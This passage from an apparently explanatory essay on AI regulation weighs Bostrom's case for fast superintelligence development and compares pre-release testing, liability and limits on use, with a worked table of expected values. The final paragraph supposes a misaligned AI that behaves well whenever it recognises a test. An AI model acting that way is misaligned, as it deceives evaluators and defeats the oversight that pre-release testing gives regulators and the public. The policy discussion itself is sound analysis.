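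Bostrom's calculations also count only people alive now, deliberately leaving out future generations, whose existence depends on avoiding extinction. In a forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that choosing a date would require considering other important factors. Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Another weakness of the surgery comparison is that a patient decides for himself, whereas a developer who launches a superintelligence takes the risk on behalf of everyone, including healthy young people who would rather wait.

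Bostrom still supports some restriction. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. Researchers could presumably learn more from studying a real system than from waiting for one. But a race would make the pause hard to maintain, because it would come when the leader had the most to gain from going ahead. The system might also be dangerous while still in the laboratory.

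### Testing, liability and limits on use

To reduce the danger without waiting decades, a government can require tests, make developers pay for harm, or limit what people may do with AI. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, find that taxing developers for the harm they impose on society doesn't produce the best outcome, because developers and regulators disagree about the risks and regulators can't observe what developers expect. The paper proposes that the regulator first decide whether to allow immediate release or require a controlled trial, and then use what the trial reveals. A trial might include releasing a model to a small group of users or hiring people to attack it.

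Liability has a similar weakness. A developer who is sure that a product is safe won't worry about a penalty for harm, however large. A simple comparison shows how much this matters. Suppose that an AI is worth 100 to society if it is safe and does 400 of damage if it isn't. The developer receives the whole benefit and can afford to pay for the damage. A blunt limit on use removes half of both the benefit and the damage, while a precise one removes 10% of the benefit and 80% of the damage. A test costs 5, catches 80% of unsafe systems and never rejects a safe one. The expected value to society is then:

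| Policy | If the chance of danger is 10% | If the chance of danger is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate release | 50 | −50 |
| Liability, developer judges the risk correctly | 50 | 0 (no release) |
| Liability, developer believes the risk is 5% | 50 | −50 |
| Blunt limit on use | 25 | −25 |
| Precise limit on use | 73 | 39 |
| Test before release | 77 | 41 |

The objection is about the blunt limit, which halves the value of a good technology and still leaves a bad one worse than no release at all. The test and the precise limit both do better than immediate release because they remove much more of the damage than of the benefit. Liability helps only if the developer judges the risk correctly, but it doesn't require the regulator to know the risk.

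These rankings depend on how well the test works. If the test caught only 20% of unsafe systems, perhaps because a misaligned AI behaved well whenever it recognised a test, it would raise the value at a 10% chance of danger only from 50 to 53. At a 30% chance, releasing even a system that had passed would do more harm than good on average.
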